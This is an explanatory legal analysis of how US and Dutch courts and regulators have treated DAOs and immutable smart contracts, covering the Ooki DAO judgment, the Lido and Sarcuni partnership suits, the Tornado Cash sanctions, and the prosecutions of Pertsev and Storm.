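Orrick rejected this in *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022), relying mainly on the administrator keys. The CFTC could have sued bZeroX for using the keys to run the protocol. Token holders now controlled the same keys through their votes, so the agency could sue them as an organization. He said this was true "at least in this specific case". His reasoning would have been much harder to apply to a protocol whose code nobody could change.

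Orrick also had to decide whether the DAO was an unincorporated association, which California law defines as a group of people joined by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose. He found consent because holders could always sell their tokens or give them away. The common purpose was governing the DAO, and he thought voting against a proposal, or not voting at all, could serve that purpose as well as voting for it.

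The outside groups cited cases in which California courts had refused to treat street gangs as associations because their purposes were unlawful. Orrick replied that running a trading platform is lawful if the operator follows the regulations. The gang cases oddly imply that an organization might avoid suit under the state definition if its purposes were thoroughly criminal. But the federal definition doesn't require a lawful purpose, and Orrick found that Ooki DAO met it too.

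Under California law, courts also consider whether fairness requires recognizing the group as a legal entity. Orrick thought it did, because the protocol was operating without registration and "someone must be responsible".

The chat box and the forum were the only means of contact the DAO offered the public, so Orrick considered them a reasonable way to notify it. The notice had also reached members, who discussed the lawsuit on the forum and held a snapshot vote on how to respond. At a hearing that December, the CFTC revealed that Bean and Kistner still held tokens, and Orrick had the agency serve them as well, as a precaution.

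Orrick defined membership more broadly than the CFTC did. He suggested that people who held tokens without voting also belonged to the DAO, since the point of holding a token was to be able to vote. That would remove the distinction between voters and non-voters that Mersinger considered unfair. However, the CFTC had sued only the organization, and Orrick thought it unclear whether the agency could make individual token holders pay a penalty.

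### A judgment that nobody contested

The December 2022 ruling decided that the CFTC could sue the DAO, but left open whether the DAO had broken the law. Nobody appeared on the DAO's behalf to argue that question. Jason Civalleri, a lawyer at the cryptocurrency investment firm Grayscale, gave a likely reason in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*. Anyone who defended the DAO in court would reveal that they were a member, and might then be personally liable for what it had done. The CFTC's theory of liability therefore discouraged members, who had the most reason to challenge it, from doing so.

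When a defendant doesn't appear, a court can assume that the facts in the complaint are true and enter a default judgment. Orrick did this on June 8, 2023, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023), but he still had to decide whether those facts amounted to a violation. The Commodity Exchange Act applies to any "person", which it defines to include associations, so he held that it covered Ooki DAO.

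He also needed to find that the DAO had enough contact with the United States. The DAO had offered the protocol to Americans, and some token holders had voted from the country. Kistner had acted for the DAO while in the United States, and Bean had advertised the protocol on Twitter from there.

Orrick found three violations. The DAO had run leveraged trades for ordinary customers outside a registered exchange. It had acted as a futures commission merchant, a type of broker that takes customers' orders and collateral, without registering as one. And it had failed to check its customers' identities, which such brokers are required to do. The law allowed a penalty of $214,514 for each violation, for a total of $643,542.

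*Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023) also permanently banned the DAO from trading on regulated markets and from registering with the CFTC. It required the DAO to take down its website, and any US web host or domain registrar notified of the order to remove the DAO's trading pages. The outside groups opposed the takedown, but Orrick thought it might be the only way to give the injunction any effect. The order did not mention the people running the blockchains that stored the smart contracts. The CFTC's complaint had asked for restitution to customers, but the judgment set no amount.

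The CFTC (2023) called the decision "precedent-setting", while the lawyers Blockworks consulted thought it had limited value as precedent. The lawyers are closer to the truth, since a trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges and no appeals court reviewed this one. But the ruling that a DAO can be an association deserves some weight, because the outside groups argued against it at length and Orrick answered them.

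The facts got much less scrutiny. The outside groups disputed how much control the token holders had, but they were not parties to the case, and Orrick relied on the complaint and his own earlier order. He also wrote that the founders had "admitted" running the platform unlawfully, although their settlement expressly avoided any admission. A defendant's lawyer would probably have pointed out the discrepancy.

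### Why a duty to register made the case easier

The CFTC accused the Ooki DAO of violating the law directly, by offering a regulated service without registering, so it did not have to prove wrongdoing by users or intent by the DAO. The claims against Napster and Grokster, by contrast, depended on their users' infringement, and since the Cox ruling a contributory infringement claim also requires intent.

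For the two registration counts, the CFTC had to show only that the DAO carried on the regulated activity without being registered, and it could check registration in its own records. The agency could show the lack of identity checks just as easily, because the DAO's website advertised it as an advantage.

The CFTC did not need Kistner's remarks about regulators to prove a violation. In the default judgment, Orrick cited the founders' apparent aim of avoiding regulation as a reason to expect further violations and therefore to grant an injunction. The DAO would have been just as liable if the founders had kept quiet, although such silence can defeat a claim of inducement.

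A duty to register makes it easy to show that an organization broke the law, but it does not determine which individuals are liable. Under the Commodity Exchange Act, people can be liable for an organization's violations if, for example, they controlled it or aided and abetted the violations. Both grounds depend on what those people knew or whether they acted in good faith. The CFTC avoided these questions by treating the founders as members, and Mersinger objected to this approach.

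The theory also applies only to activity that a legislature has already regulated. The CFTC could use it because US law had long required exchanges and futures brokers to register. A regulator could use the theory against an AI network only if a law required someone to register or get a license before training a model or running it for others.

### Suits that treat token holders as partners

The CFTC did not pursue the DAO's ordinary token holders, but private plaintiffs have sued some of them. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, users who had lost cryptocurrency in a phishing attack, apparently the one whose victims the DAO had voted to compensate, sued people and firms that allegedly held the DAO's tokens. They claimed that the DAO had been negligent and that its token holders were partners in it.

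In March 2023 a federal judge in southern California ruled that, on the facts alleged, the DAO could be a general partnership. The law firm Proskauer said this was apparently the first time a court had considered in substance what a DAO is under state law. According to Proskauer's *From Code to Consequence*, the ruling meant that anyone who held the governance token at the relevant time could be jointly and severally liable. A plaintiff could then collect the whole loss from any one of them, however few tokens they owned.

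*Samuels v. Lido DAO* concerns a service that pools users' ether and earns rewards by helping to run the Ethereum blockchain. Andrew Samuels bought Lido's tokens on an exchange, lost money, and claimed that the tokens were unregistered securities. The *Amended Complaint* (2024) from his lawyers, Gerstein Harrow, named as defendants the DAO and four investors: Paradigm, Dragonfly, Robot Ventures and a company in the Andreessen Horowitz group. Like the copyright owners who sued Napster's backers, Samuels sued investors who could afford to pay.

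Unlike Ooki, Lido did not default. Some of its token holders formed a company to appear in court and prevent a default, according to Winston & Strawn's *DAOs Watch Out* (2024). That company, Dolphin CL, argued that Lido was "just autonomous software that runs without human management", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025).

Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the argument in November 2024, finding that Samuels had alleged enough to show an organization run by people. He applied the rule that people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership "whether or not the persons intend" to do so, as quoted in The Defiant's *California Rules Governance Participants Are Liable for Lido DAO's Actions*. He let the case continue against some investors, relying chiefly on the claim that they had "meaningfully participated" in the DAO. He did not settle who else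 might be a partner, according to Fenwick's *The Legal Landscape for DAOs*.

Miles Jennings, the top lawyer at Andreessen Horowitz's cryptocurrency arm, warned that even posting in a DAO's forum could now make someone liable. His firm had an obvious interest in the outcome, and his reading goes further than a test of meaningful participation requires. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, on Eric Goldman's blog, raises a more modest worry that people who buy tokens later might take on debts from before their purchase.

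The courts and the CFTC have not agreed on who belongs to a DAO. Someone who bought a few tokens and never voted would not be a member under the CFTC's definition and probably would not be liable under the *Lido* ruling, but could be liable under the *Sarcuni* ruling.

Both rulings in the private lawsuits came on motions to dismiss, when a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether the case can continue. As of early December 2026, there seems to have been no further decision on partnership in the *Lido* case, and no court seems to have found, after hearing evidence, that a DAO's token holders were partners.

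### Legal forms for DAOs

A DAO's members risk becoming partners mainly because they haven't chosen another legal form. Wyoming began letting DAOs register as limited liability companies in 2021, and Tennessee and Utah later passed laws of their own. In March 2024 Wyoming also gave DAOs legal status as nonprofit organizations, as the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog reported in its coverage of the *Lido* ruling. The new form, a decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association (DUNA), requires at least 100 members. A DUNA can own property, run a business, and sue or be sued in its own name, but it can't pay out its profits as dividends. Its members aren't liable for its debts merely because they are members.

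Jennings responded to the *Lido* ruling by urging DAOs to adopt the DUNA form. It would protect members but not the DAO, so a DUNA that ran an unregistered exchange would be as liable as Ooki DAO was. Regulators might welcome the change, since they would have a recognized defendant to sue, and members could come to court with less fear of paying the judgment themselves. But the form is optional, and founders who want regulators to find nobody in charge have little reason to choose it.

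## Can a government sanction software that nobody controls? The Tornado Cash sanctions

Judge Orrick allowed the suit against Ooki DAO mainly because its token holders had the keys to change its code. The developers of Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from, permanently gave up the keys to its most important contracts in 2020. The US Treasury sanctioned the service anyway in August 2022. Two trial judges upheld the sanctions, but in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not block the unchangeable contracts, because nobody can own them.

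### How Tornado Cash hides a payment

Public blockchains record every payment permanently, and anyone can read the record. It shows addresses instead of names, but someone who learns that an address belongs to Alice can follow everything she does with it. A mixer breaks this trail. In the simplest kind, customers send coins to a company, which pools them and pays them out to new addresses. Customers have to trust the company not to steal the money or keep records. *Tornado Cash and Blockchain Privacy* (Nadler and Schär, 2023) explains how Tornado Cash does the same job with smart contracts and no company.

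Suppose Alice wants to hide the source of 1 ether. Her computer picks two secret random numbers, k and r, and runs k followed by r through a hash function, which turns any input into a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly reverse. She sends 1 ether and the fingerprint, C = H(k‖r), to a pool contract that accepts only deposits of exactly 1 ether. The contract locks up the ether and adds C to a public list.

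Other people deposit 1 ether each into the same pool. Everyone can see that Alice made a deposit, but her ether is one of many identical amounts. If she were the only user, anyone could trace her withdrawal, so her privacy depends on how many others take part. The contract hashes the fingerprints in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one number represents the whole list. Twenty rounds are enough for 2²⁰ (1,048,576) deposits, and Alice needs only 20 other values to show that her C is on the list.

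When she wants her money back, Alice creates a new address with no history. Her computer then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here, the proof shows that she knows the k and r behind one of the fingerprints on the list, without revealing which one. She also submits a fingerprint of k alone, and the proof shows that this k belongs to the same deposit.

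The contract checks the proof, checks that nobody has used that fingerprint of k before, and sends 1 ether to the new address. The second check stops Alice from withdrawing twice. Nobody else knows k and r, so nobody can match her withdrawal to her deposit.

Alice's new address has no ether to pay the fee that Ethereum, the blockchain where Tornado Cash mainly runs, charges for every transaction. Sending ether from her old address would link the two addresses again. She can instead use a relayer, a third party who submits the withdrawal and pays the network fee in return for a cut of it. The relayer never holds her money, because the contract pays her share directly to her new address.

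### Who ran which part

The pool contracts could originally be changed. According to Judge Don Willett's appeals court opinion in *Van Loon v. TREA* (2024), the developers gave up control of them in 2020 at a "trusted setup ceremony" with more than 1,100 participants. The ceremony also produced the starting numbers that the proof system needs. These numbers are derived from random secrets, and anyone who knew all the secrets could forge proofs. Nadler and Schär count 1,114 people who each contributed a secret in turn. The system is safe as long as at least one of them threw theirs away.

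Other parts of the service still had people behind them.

| Part | What it did | Who could change or stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pool contracts | Held deposits and paid withdrawals | Nobody, after 2020 |
| Website | Gave ordinary users an easy way to reach the pools | Whoever ran the site |
| Relayers | Submitted withdrawals for a fee | Each relayer, for its own service |
| Relayer registry | Listed approved relayers and charged most of them a fee | It was a changeable contract |
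| DAO and its token, TORN | Voted on new features and optional settings | Holders who locked up their tokens in order to vote |
| Founders | Wrote and published the code | Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev and Roman Semenov themselves |

The registry fee went to TORN holders who had locked their tokens in the governance contract. Most holders never did this, so they could not vote or collect the fee. The DAO had no power over the pools.

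### What the Treasury sanctioned

On August 8, 2022, the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, put the Tornado Cash website, 37 smart contracts and a donation address on its sanctions list. At least twenty of the contracts were immutable. OFAC had listed mixers before, but those held their customers' money. Nadler and Schär say this was the first time OFAC had targeted a protocol that did not hold its users' money.

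The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022) reports that more than $7 billion had been laundered through the service since 2019, including over $455 million that the Lazarus Group, a North Korean state hacking group, stole in a single heist. The $7 billion is probably everything that passed through the service, because firms that trace cryptocurrency estimated that almost 30% of deposits came from illicit activity. That share would still be about $2 billion.

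The sanctions rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. It lets the president block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, so the Treasury needed a foreign person or organization with an interest in some property. Six users sued in Texas in September 2022, arguing among other things that software is not a person. Two months later, the Treasury withdrew and immediately reissued the sanctions. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Designates DPRK Weapons Representatives* (2022) cited support for North Korea as a second legal ground and described Tornado Cash as "an entity" that uses smart contracts to provide services.

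OFAC explained that the sanctioned entity consisted of the founders, other developers and the DAO. According to the law firm Willkie (2022), the sanctions did not extend to any of these people individually. A year later, OFAC sanctioned Semenov by name, as Money Laundering News' *Complex Civil and Criminal Cases Converge* (2023) reported.

The sanctions barred Americans from using the contracts, even for lawful purposes. One plaintiff, Tyler Almeida, had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine's war effort because he feared Russian hackers would trace the gift to him. People with money in the pools could apply for a license to withdraw it, and OFAC said that anyone could still work with the published code. The website went down while the contracts kept running, according to *OFAC Redesignates Tornado Cash* by the law firm Freshfields.

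### Two trial judges sided with the Treasury

Judge Robert Pitman ruled against the six users in August 2023. He found in his *Order* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, 2023) that Tornado Cash was an association, which he took to mean a body of people who have combined for a common purpose. It had advertised jobs, kept a fund to pay important contributors and set the terms on which relayers earned money. The users objected that many token holders had never agreed to anything. Pitman compared them to shareholders who don't vote, since a company still exists without their participation.

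He then had to decide whether the smart contracts were property. OFAC's regulations define property to include "contracts of any nature whatsoever", and Pitman thought a smart contract was a kind of unilateral contract, a standing offer that a person accepts by doing something. The users had compared the smart contracts to vending machines, and he pointed out that a vending machine makes this kind of offer.

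The Treasury also had to show that Tornado Cash had an interest in the contracts. Pitman found that it did, because relayers generated fees for the DAO. The users replied that relayers were optional, but about 84% of transactions used them.

A Florida judge, T. Kent Wetherell, upheld the sanctions in October 2023 in a separate suit by Coin Center, a cryptocurrency advocacy group. He also rejected Coin Center's claim that the sanctions violated the First Amendment by taking away a tool for private donations, according to *Government Blocking of "Tornado Cash" Cryptocurrency-Related Service Was Legal* on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

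Pitman had deferred heavily to OFAC, asking only whether its reading was "plainly inconsistent" with its regulations. In June 2024, while the Texas users' appeal was pending, the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* that judges must interpret statutes for themselves rather than defer to an agency's view. The Treasury could no longer win just by showing that its reading was possible.

### Why the Fifth Circuit said immutable code is not property

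The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reversed Pitman's ruling on November 26, 2024. IEEPA does not define property, so Willett, writing for the three judges, used the word's ordinary meaning in 1977, taken from dictionaries of the time. Under that meaning, property is something a person can own, and an owner normally has some control over it and can exclude others from it.

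The pool contracts failed this test. Nobody, including the people who had written them, could change them, remove them or keep anyone from using them. Willett added that the North Korean hackers could withdraw their money despite the sanctions. This is weaker support for his conclusion, because a sanctioned target's foreign assets often stay in use, but the argument about exclusion doesn't depend on it.

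The Treasury then relied on its own broader definition of property. Willett answered that everything on OFAC's list, from bank deposits to patents, is something a person can own, so the general words in the list should also cover only things a person can own. He also thought that the pools were neither contracts nor services.

A contract needs at least two parties. If an operator controls a mixer, the operator and a user who sends it money can make an agreement through the software, but an immutable pool has no operator to make or accept an offer. Willett used the vending machine comparison against the Treasury, since a vending machine's owner can restock, move or unplug it, and nobody could do any of those things to the pools. He also defined a service as human effort and considered the pools a tool that people use.

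The judges also disagreed about the fees. Pitman had seen a regular stream of revenue from the contracts to the DAO. Willett found that the money came from the changeable registry and went to individual holders who had locked up their tokens. The Treasury had not shown that any of them were foreign, or that Tornado Cash as an organization received anything. Willett's account of where the fee arose is more exact, but Pitman's view has some economic basis, because without the pools relayers would have had no withdrawals to charge for.

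The property law blog Inverse Condemnation accepted the court's conclusion but doubted that such code fits any traditional idea of property. Willett acknowledged that the result is uncomfortable. The developers put the pools out of the Treasury's reach by giving up control, but the pools could still do as much harm as before. Other developers can do the same, though they would lose the ability to intervene. bZeroX could pause its trading protocol after the attacks of 2020 only because it had kept its keys.

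### What the court left undecided

The six users had sued only over the immutable contracts, as the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024), and Willett did not decide whether OFAC could block the changeable ones. His reasoning suggests that it often could, since somebody can disconnect a changeable contract and use it to make agreements with users. The Treasury would still have to show that a foreign person had an interest in the contract. The website looks easier to sanction than the pools, because somebody can own a domain name and take a site offline.

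Coin Center thought this would matter little for Tornado Cash, arguing in *How does Tornado Cash actually work?* that every sanctioned address with a human operator was a donation address, a side service that never controlled users' money, or a contract no longer in use. But the main contracts of many other protocols can still be upgraded by the people who run them. Bloomberg Law's *'Smart Contracts' Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* describes a law that requires DAOs to use contracts they can upgrade or amend, which could bring those contracts within OFAC's reach.

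Willett also declined to decide whether Tornado Cash was an "entity." The appeal therefore left open whether founders, developers and token holders together form an organization that the government can sanction, and no appeals court has endorsed that claim.

### How the lawsuits ended

The Treasury did not ask the Supreme Court to review the ruling. On March 21, 2025, it took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list, citing "novel legal and policy issues" and describing the decision as discretionary, according to WorldECR's *Treasury lifts sanctions on crypto mixer Tornado Cash following legal challenge* (2025). The Treasury left Semenov on the list. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Notice* (2025) informed the Texas court of the delisting, and the government argued that there was nothing left to decide.

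The users still wanted a judgment, since the Treasury could otherwise impose the same sanctions again. Pitman agreed in April 2025. He noted that the government had not ruled out reimposing them, according to Bitcoinist's *Crypto Privacy Victory*. He declared the sanctions unlawful and permanently barred the government from enforcing them, and the government did not appeal by the deadline.

Coin Center's appeal in Florida ended in July 2025, after both sides asked the Eleventh Circuit to close it. The court threw out Wetherell's ruling and ordered the case dismissed, according to CryptoSlate's *US Court vacates Tornado Cash sanctions ruling, orders Florida case dismissal*, so neither trial ruling for the Treasury still stands. The Fifth Circuit's decision binds only the federal trial courts in its three states, and a court elsewhere could disagree with it.

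### What Congress would have to change

Willett wrote that Congress might update IEEPA to cover technology such as mixing software, but that judges could not. Adding ownerless software to the definition of property would not be enough, because the act also requires a foreign person to have an interest in the property. The North Korean hackers had an interest in their own deposits, not in the code that held them. Congress would need to replace that requirement too, for example by letting the president ban dealings with a listed piece of software when a foreign adversary is using it to cause serious harm. The government would then not have to prove that the software's developers and token holders form an organization.

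Such a law could bind only people, because the software would keep running. It would also need an exception for people who never chose to deal with the software. Willett pointed out that anyone can send ether to a stranger through Tornado Cash, so a ban on receiving such payments could make people liable for ones they neither wanted nor knew about.

A new law would also face a free speech challenge, and courts have little precedent on the question. The Texas users dropped their First Amendment claim on appeal, and the Florida ruling on that issue no longer stands. The law would be more likely to survive if Congress kept OFAC's distinction, which forbade using the contracts but allowed publishing or studying the code.

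Coin Center suggested sanctioning the addresses from which hackers deposit money, which would need no new law. OFAC had already listed the Lazarus Group itself. But a hacker can create a new address in moments. According to Pitman's order, some of the stolen ether went first to a second address, which then sent 2,000 ether into Tornado Cash in batches of 100.

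## When is a developer criminally liable for a protocol that others use?

The Fifth Circuit ruled that Tornado Cash's unchangeable contracts could not be sanctioned, but the ruling did not protect the people who wrote them from prosecution. Two of the three founders have stood trial over criminals' use of the service. A Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, but could not agree on two other, more serious charges. Roman Semenov, the third founder, faces similar charges in the United States but was at large during Storm's trial.

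Neither conviction is final. Pertsev is waiting for his appeal hearing, and Storm has asked his trial judge to acquit him.

### Why a Dutch court held Pertsev responsible

Pertsev was arrested on August 10, 2022, two days after the Treasury announced its sanctions. The charge concerned 535,809 ether, worth about $1.2 billion, that hackers had stolen in 36 thefts and sent through Tornado Cash. The Court of East Brabant (2024) called this a minimum, because investigators had counted only publicly known hacks of more than $5 million. Without those restrictions, the total was $2.2 billion.

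Dutch law makes it a crime to conceal or disguise where the proceeds of a crime came from, where they went or who owns them. The offense does not require the defendant to have held the proceeds, so it did not help Pertsev that Tornado Cash never had custody of its users' money. Much of the American litigation depends on custody.

Pertsev argued that if anyone laundered money, it was the users. The court disagreed, because the software itself broke the link between a deposit and a withdrawal. A thief who used Tornado Cash might also be guilty, but that did not make it merely the thief's tool.

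The court then had to connect the software's operation to a person. Pertsev, Storm and Semenov had written most of the code, run the project through their company and presented themselves to the press as its managers. Pertsev argued that he had no power over contracts that nobody could change. The judges pointed out that he and his partners had deliberately made them unchangeable, and said that he should have built in a way to stop abuse if he had wanted one.

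Six months later, Judge Willett of the Fifth Circuit also accepted that nobody could change the pools, but he reached the opposite conclusion because he was answering a different question. He asked whether anyone owned the pools in 2022, while the Dutch judges asked who was responsible for how they worked, which can include a designer who no longer controls them.

The founders' handover to a DAO in December 2020 did not help Pertsev either. Token holders could not change the core contracts, and the court doubted that the founders had really given up power over the rest. The three founders and a couple of investors received 30% of the 10 million tokens. The founders' team remained the main source of ideas and code, sometimes made changes without consulting token holders, and kept turnout low by not announcing proposals on public channels.

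Dutch law also requires intent, but a weak form called conditional intent is enough: the defendant must have knowingly accepted a significant chance that the money came from crime. International anti-money-laundering officials had warned about mixers since 2014, and Pertsev belonged to chat groups that discussed stolen ether arriving in the pools. The founders knew about the theft of some $600 million from the network behind the game Axie Infinity before the thieves put almost $450 million of it through Tornado Cash in April and May 2022. Police and victims wrote to Pertsev for help, and the founders drafted a standard reply saying they could do nothing.

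Pertsev offered three pieces of evidence that he had not accepted the risk:

- In June 2020 the team released a tool with which users could prove where their money came from. The court noted that it was optional, so thieves could ignore it.
- In April 2022 the team began checking users' addresses against a list of sanctioned ones. The check ran only on the website, and a thief could avoid it by first moving the ether to a new address. Pertsev admitted that he had known it would not stop hackers.
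- The founders had taken legal advice that US rules did not require them to build in controls. The court considered this irrelevant, because someone with no duty to run checks can still commit money laundering.

He also invoked a Dutch law that protects communication providers from prosecution if they obey a prosecutor's order to remove illegal data. The court held that moving cryptocurrency anonymously is not a communication service.

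The judges sentenced the Tornado Cash developer to five years and four months in prison, as the prosecutor had asked. He also lost a Porsche and about €1.9 million in cryptocurrency, according to the Dutch judiciary's English summary, *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (Rechtspraak, 2024).

The reasoning about intent is the strongest part of the judgment, because the chats and the messages from victims leave little doubt about what Pertsev knew by 2022. The reasoning that attributes the software's acts to its designer is weaker, because the court treated the software as if it had carried out each act of concealment, although a user had to start each one. The court also counted the May 2020 ceremony, at which the developers gave up control of the pools, among the steps that made the service more attractive to criminals. A developer can therefore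 be blamed for giving up control under this judgment, as well as for keeping it and not using it.

### The state of Pertsev's appeal

His case is now before the Court of Appeal in 's-Hertogenbosch, which can reconsider the facts as well as the law. He left pretrial detention in early 2025 to work on the appeal. As of mid-2026 the court had not announced a hearing date, but DeFi Education Fund's *Can Code Commit a Crime?* reports hope for a hearing in 2027.

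Pertsev's lawyer, Judith de Boer, argues that the trial court treated a neutral tool as criminal. She compares Tornado Cash to a getaway car, whose manufacturer nobody prosecutes. She also asks whether a developer must answer forever for code he can't change, since people kept using the pools while Pertsev was in prison.

The defense is also attacking the evidence. L33tz's *Pertsev Appeal* relied on a software developer who attended a preliminary hearing. There, the defense complained that prosecutors had proved many of the thefts with news reports, and that the prosecutors' amounts did not match those the defense found on the blockchain. It also questioned their evidence that most users came through the website, which consisted of 123 records collected from a single relayer over one week.

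Evidence that the thieves used the website could greatly strengthen a case based on what the founders controlled, because the founders could change the website but not the pools.

### The charges against Storm

In August 2023, prosecutors charged Storm with three counts of conspiracy, for conspiring to launder money, to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, and to violate US sanctions on North Korea's Lazarus Group. A conspiracy is an agreement with at least one other person to commit a crime. According to DLA Piper (2024), the money transmitting count rested on the theory that the founders had conspired with the relayers.

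The money transmitting offense, section 1960 of the federal criminal code, covers anyone who runs a business that moves money for the public in one of three ways:

- without a license that state law requires;
- without registering with FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that polices financial crime; or
- knowing that the money comes from a crime or will pay for one.

Prosecutors charged Storm under the second and third branches, which resemble two theories from the earlier cases. The second, the registration branch, works much like the CFTC's case against Ooki DAO, because a business can violate it simply by failing to register. The third applies even to a business that had no duty to register, but the government has to prove what the defendant knew.

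### Control and free speech before the trial

Judge Katherine Polk Failla denied Storm's request to dismiss the case on September 26, 2024. She said she could not, at that stage, simply accept that the government was prosecuting him "merely for writing code", as Gibson Dunn's *Digital Assets Recent Updates* (2024) quotes her. She added that a jury that believed this would acquit him.

Storm argued that a money transmitter must control the money it moves, and that he had never controlled any. FinCEN guidance from 2019 had led many developers to believe that control was the test. Failla relied on the wording of the statutes instead and held that control was not required. She also thought the indictment described a business, partly because of the relayers, the TORN tokens and a venture fund's investment in return for future profits (CoinDesk, 2024).

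The most detailed criticism of her ruling is Coin Center's *The disappointing denial of Tornado dev's motion to dismiss*. Coin Center, which had filed a brief supporting Storm, argues that the statute behind the registration duty imposes no obligations until the Treasury issues regulations. Coin Center says Failla should therefore have interpreted the regulations and, because they are ambiguous, resolved the ambiguity in his favor. This is a good argument against the registration branch, but Coin Center concedes that it does not defeat the third branch, which does not depend on the regulations. Prosecutors dropped the registration branch two months before the trial, so the objection no longer bears much on the conviction.

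Storm's other main argument was that the First Amendment protects publishing software as speech. Failla answered that the charges concerned what the code did, and that using code to further money laundering was "far from the expressive sort of coding" that deserves protection. The distinction between what code does and what it expresses comes from *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a 2001 decision by the federal appeals court for New York about a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs.

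Coin Center says that *Corley* is out of date because the appeals court that decided it, and then the Supreme Court, later protected the sale of data about doctors' prescriptions without asking whether the data was expressive. But it acknowledges that the appeals court never expressly overruled *Corley*, and a trial judge normally has to follow a precedent until a higher court overrules it. Storm will have a better chance with this argument on appeal.

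### The trial and the verdict

The trial began in July 2025 and lasted four weeks. According to Mayer Brown, the two sides seemed to agree that Storm had laundered no money himself, that he had learned that criminals were using Tornado Cash, and that other people used it lawfully. They disagreed about whether he had willingly taken part in the crimes.

Prosecutors described Tornado Cash as a business. According to the Department of Justice's *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted Of Knowingly Transmitting Criminal*, the founders built the core features, paid for critical infrastructure, promoted the service and cashed out more than $12 million in profits. More than $1 billion in criminal proceeds passed through it, and Roman Storm, one of the founders, knew of many of the thefts involved. He kept the service running after the FBI publicly blamed the Lazarus Group for the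 Axie Infinity theft.

Storm's lawyers compared Tornado Cash to a VPN (software that hides a user's internet address), an encrypted messaging app and a hammer. They argued that the pools ran without him, that users kept control of their own money throughout, and that he had never agreed with any criminal to do anything. They also pointed to his attempts to block users from some countries.

On August 6, 2025, the jury found Storm guilty on the money transmitting count but could not reach a verdict on the money laundering and sanctions counts.

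The likely reason, according to Venable (2025), is that those two counts required more proof of intent. The jurors also asked whether the sanctions covered intermediary wallets, and the answer was essentially no. Hackers had used such wallets to move stolen ether into Tornado Cash, so that answer probably made the sanctions count harder to prove.

Jurors could have believed everything Storm said about the pools and still convicted him, because Failla had already held that a money transmitter need not control the money. Mayer Brown therefore reads too much into the verdict when it infers that the jury rejected Storm's claim that he lacked control over who used the platform.

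### The acquittal motion and the Cox ruling

Storm asked Failla on September 30, 2025 to set the verdict aside, arguing that the evidence was legally insufficient. His lawyers say that failing to prevent a crime is different from agreeing to help with it. Failla has said that the stability of the verdict is "very much in play", according to DeFi Education Fund's *U.S. v. Storm* (2026). She scheduled oral argument for April 9, 2026, and no decision seems to have appeared by early December. The conviction carries a maximum of five years in prison.

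Prosecutors asked in March 2026 to retry the two undecided counts that October. The retrial is now due to begin on April 26, 2027.

The Cox ruling, released in late March, held that knowing about infringement is not enough for liability. Storm's lawyers sent it to Judge Failla within days. Prosecutors replied that it was irrelevant because Cox had discouraged infringement and Storm had done nothing comparable. They said he had told victims he had little control over the protocol, although he and his partners had made more than 250 changes to its infrastructure (The Block, *DOJ rejects Tornado Cash co-founder Roman Storm's latest bid to dismiss charges*, 2026).

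After May 2020, those changes can't have been to the pools, but they are still good evidence that Storm was running part of the service and could have made that part harder for thieves to use.

The Cox ruling probably does little to help Storm on the count he lost, because it interpreted judge-made copyright law about helping someone else to infringe. Congress wrote section 1960 to apply directly to a business that moves money it knows to be criminal, so knowledge is enough for liability if Tornado Cash was such a business and Storm agreed to run it.

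Storm's argument is stronger on the two counts that a new jury will hear, and he can support it with conspiracy cases instead of a copyright case. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Supreme Court held that merchants who sold sugar and yeast to illegal distillers had not joined the distillers' conspiracy just by supplying them. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the Court upheld the conspiracy conviction of a drug company that had sold a doctor morphine for years, in quantities far beyond any normal medical need, and had encouraged the large orders. Prosecutors will want to compare Storm to the drug company, and the defense will prefer the comparison to the sugar merchants.

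### Bitcoin Fog, a mixer that held its customers' money

Roman Sterlingov's case is much easier for prosecutors. He ran Bitcoin Fog, a custodial mixer, meaning it held its customers' coins. The Department of Justice says it moved more than 1.2 million bitcoin over ten years, worth about $400 million at the time, and that most of it came from online drug markets and other illegal marketplaces. L33tz and Baydakova, reporting on the appeal for the news site The Rage, give lower government figures of about $336 million in total and $78 million linked to such markets.

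A jury convicted Sterlingov in 2024 of conspiring to launder money and of breaking federal and state money transmission laws, and he was sentenced to twelve and a half years in prison. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the conviction in September 2026. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*, the judges found that the government had tied his conduct closely enough to Washington to try him there, and that the forensic evidence linking him to the Bitcoin Fog mixer was reliable enough.

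Sterlingov's appeal was therefore largely about where he was tried and whether the government had the right man. The ruling offers little guidance on a mixer like Tornado Cash, because a custodial mixer plainly has an operator, even if investigators have to work out who it is.

### Publishing code and running a service

Storm's supporters are right that publishing code is not the same as operating a service, and a person who had only written the pool contracts would have a strong defense. But the founders kept working on the service after the pools became unchangeable in May 2020. They maintained the website, improved the relayer software, issued a token whose value depended on people using the service, and added the relayer registry in February 2022. Most of the evidence against both men concerns this later work and what they knew while doing it.

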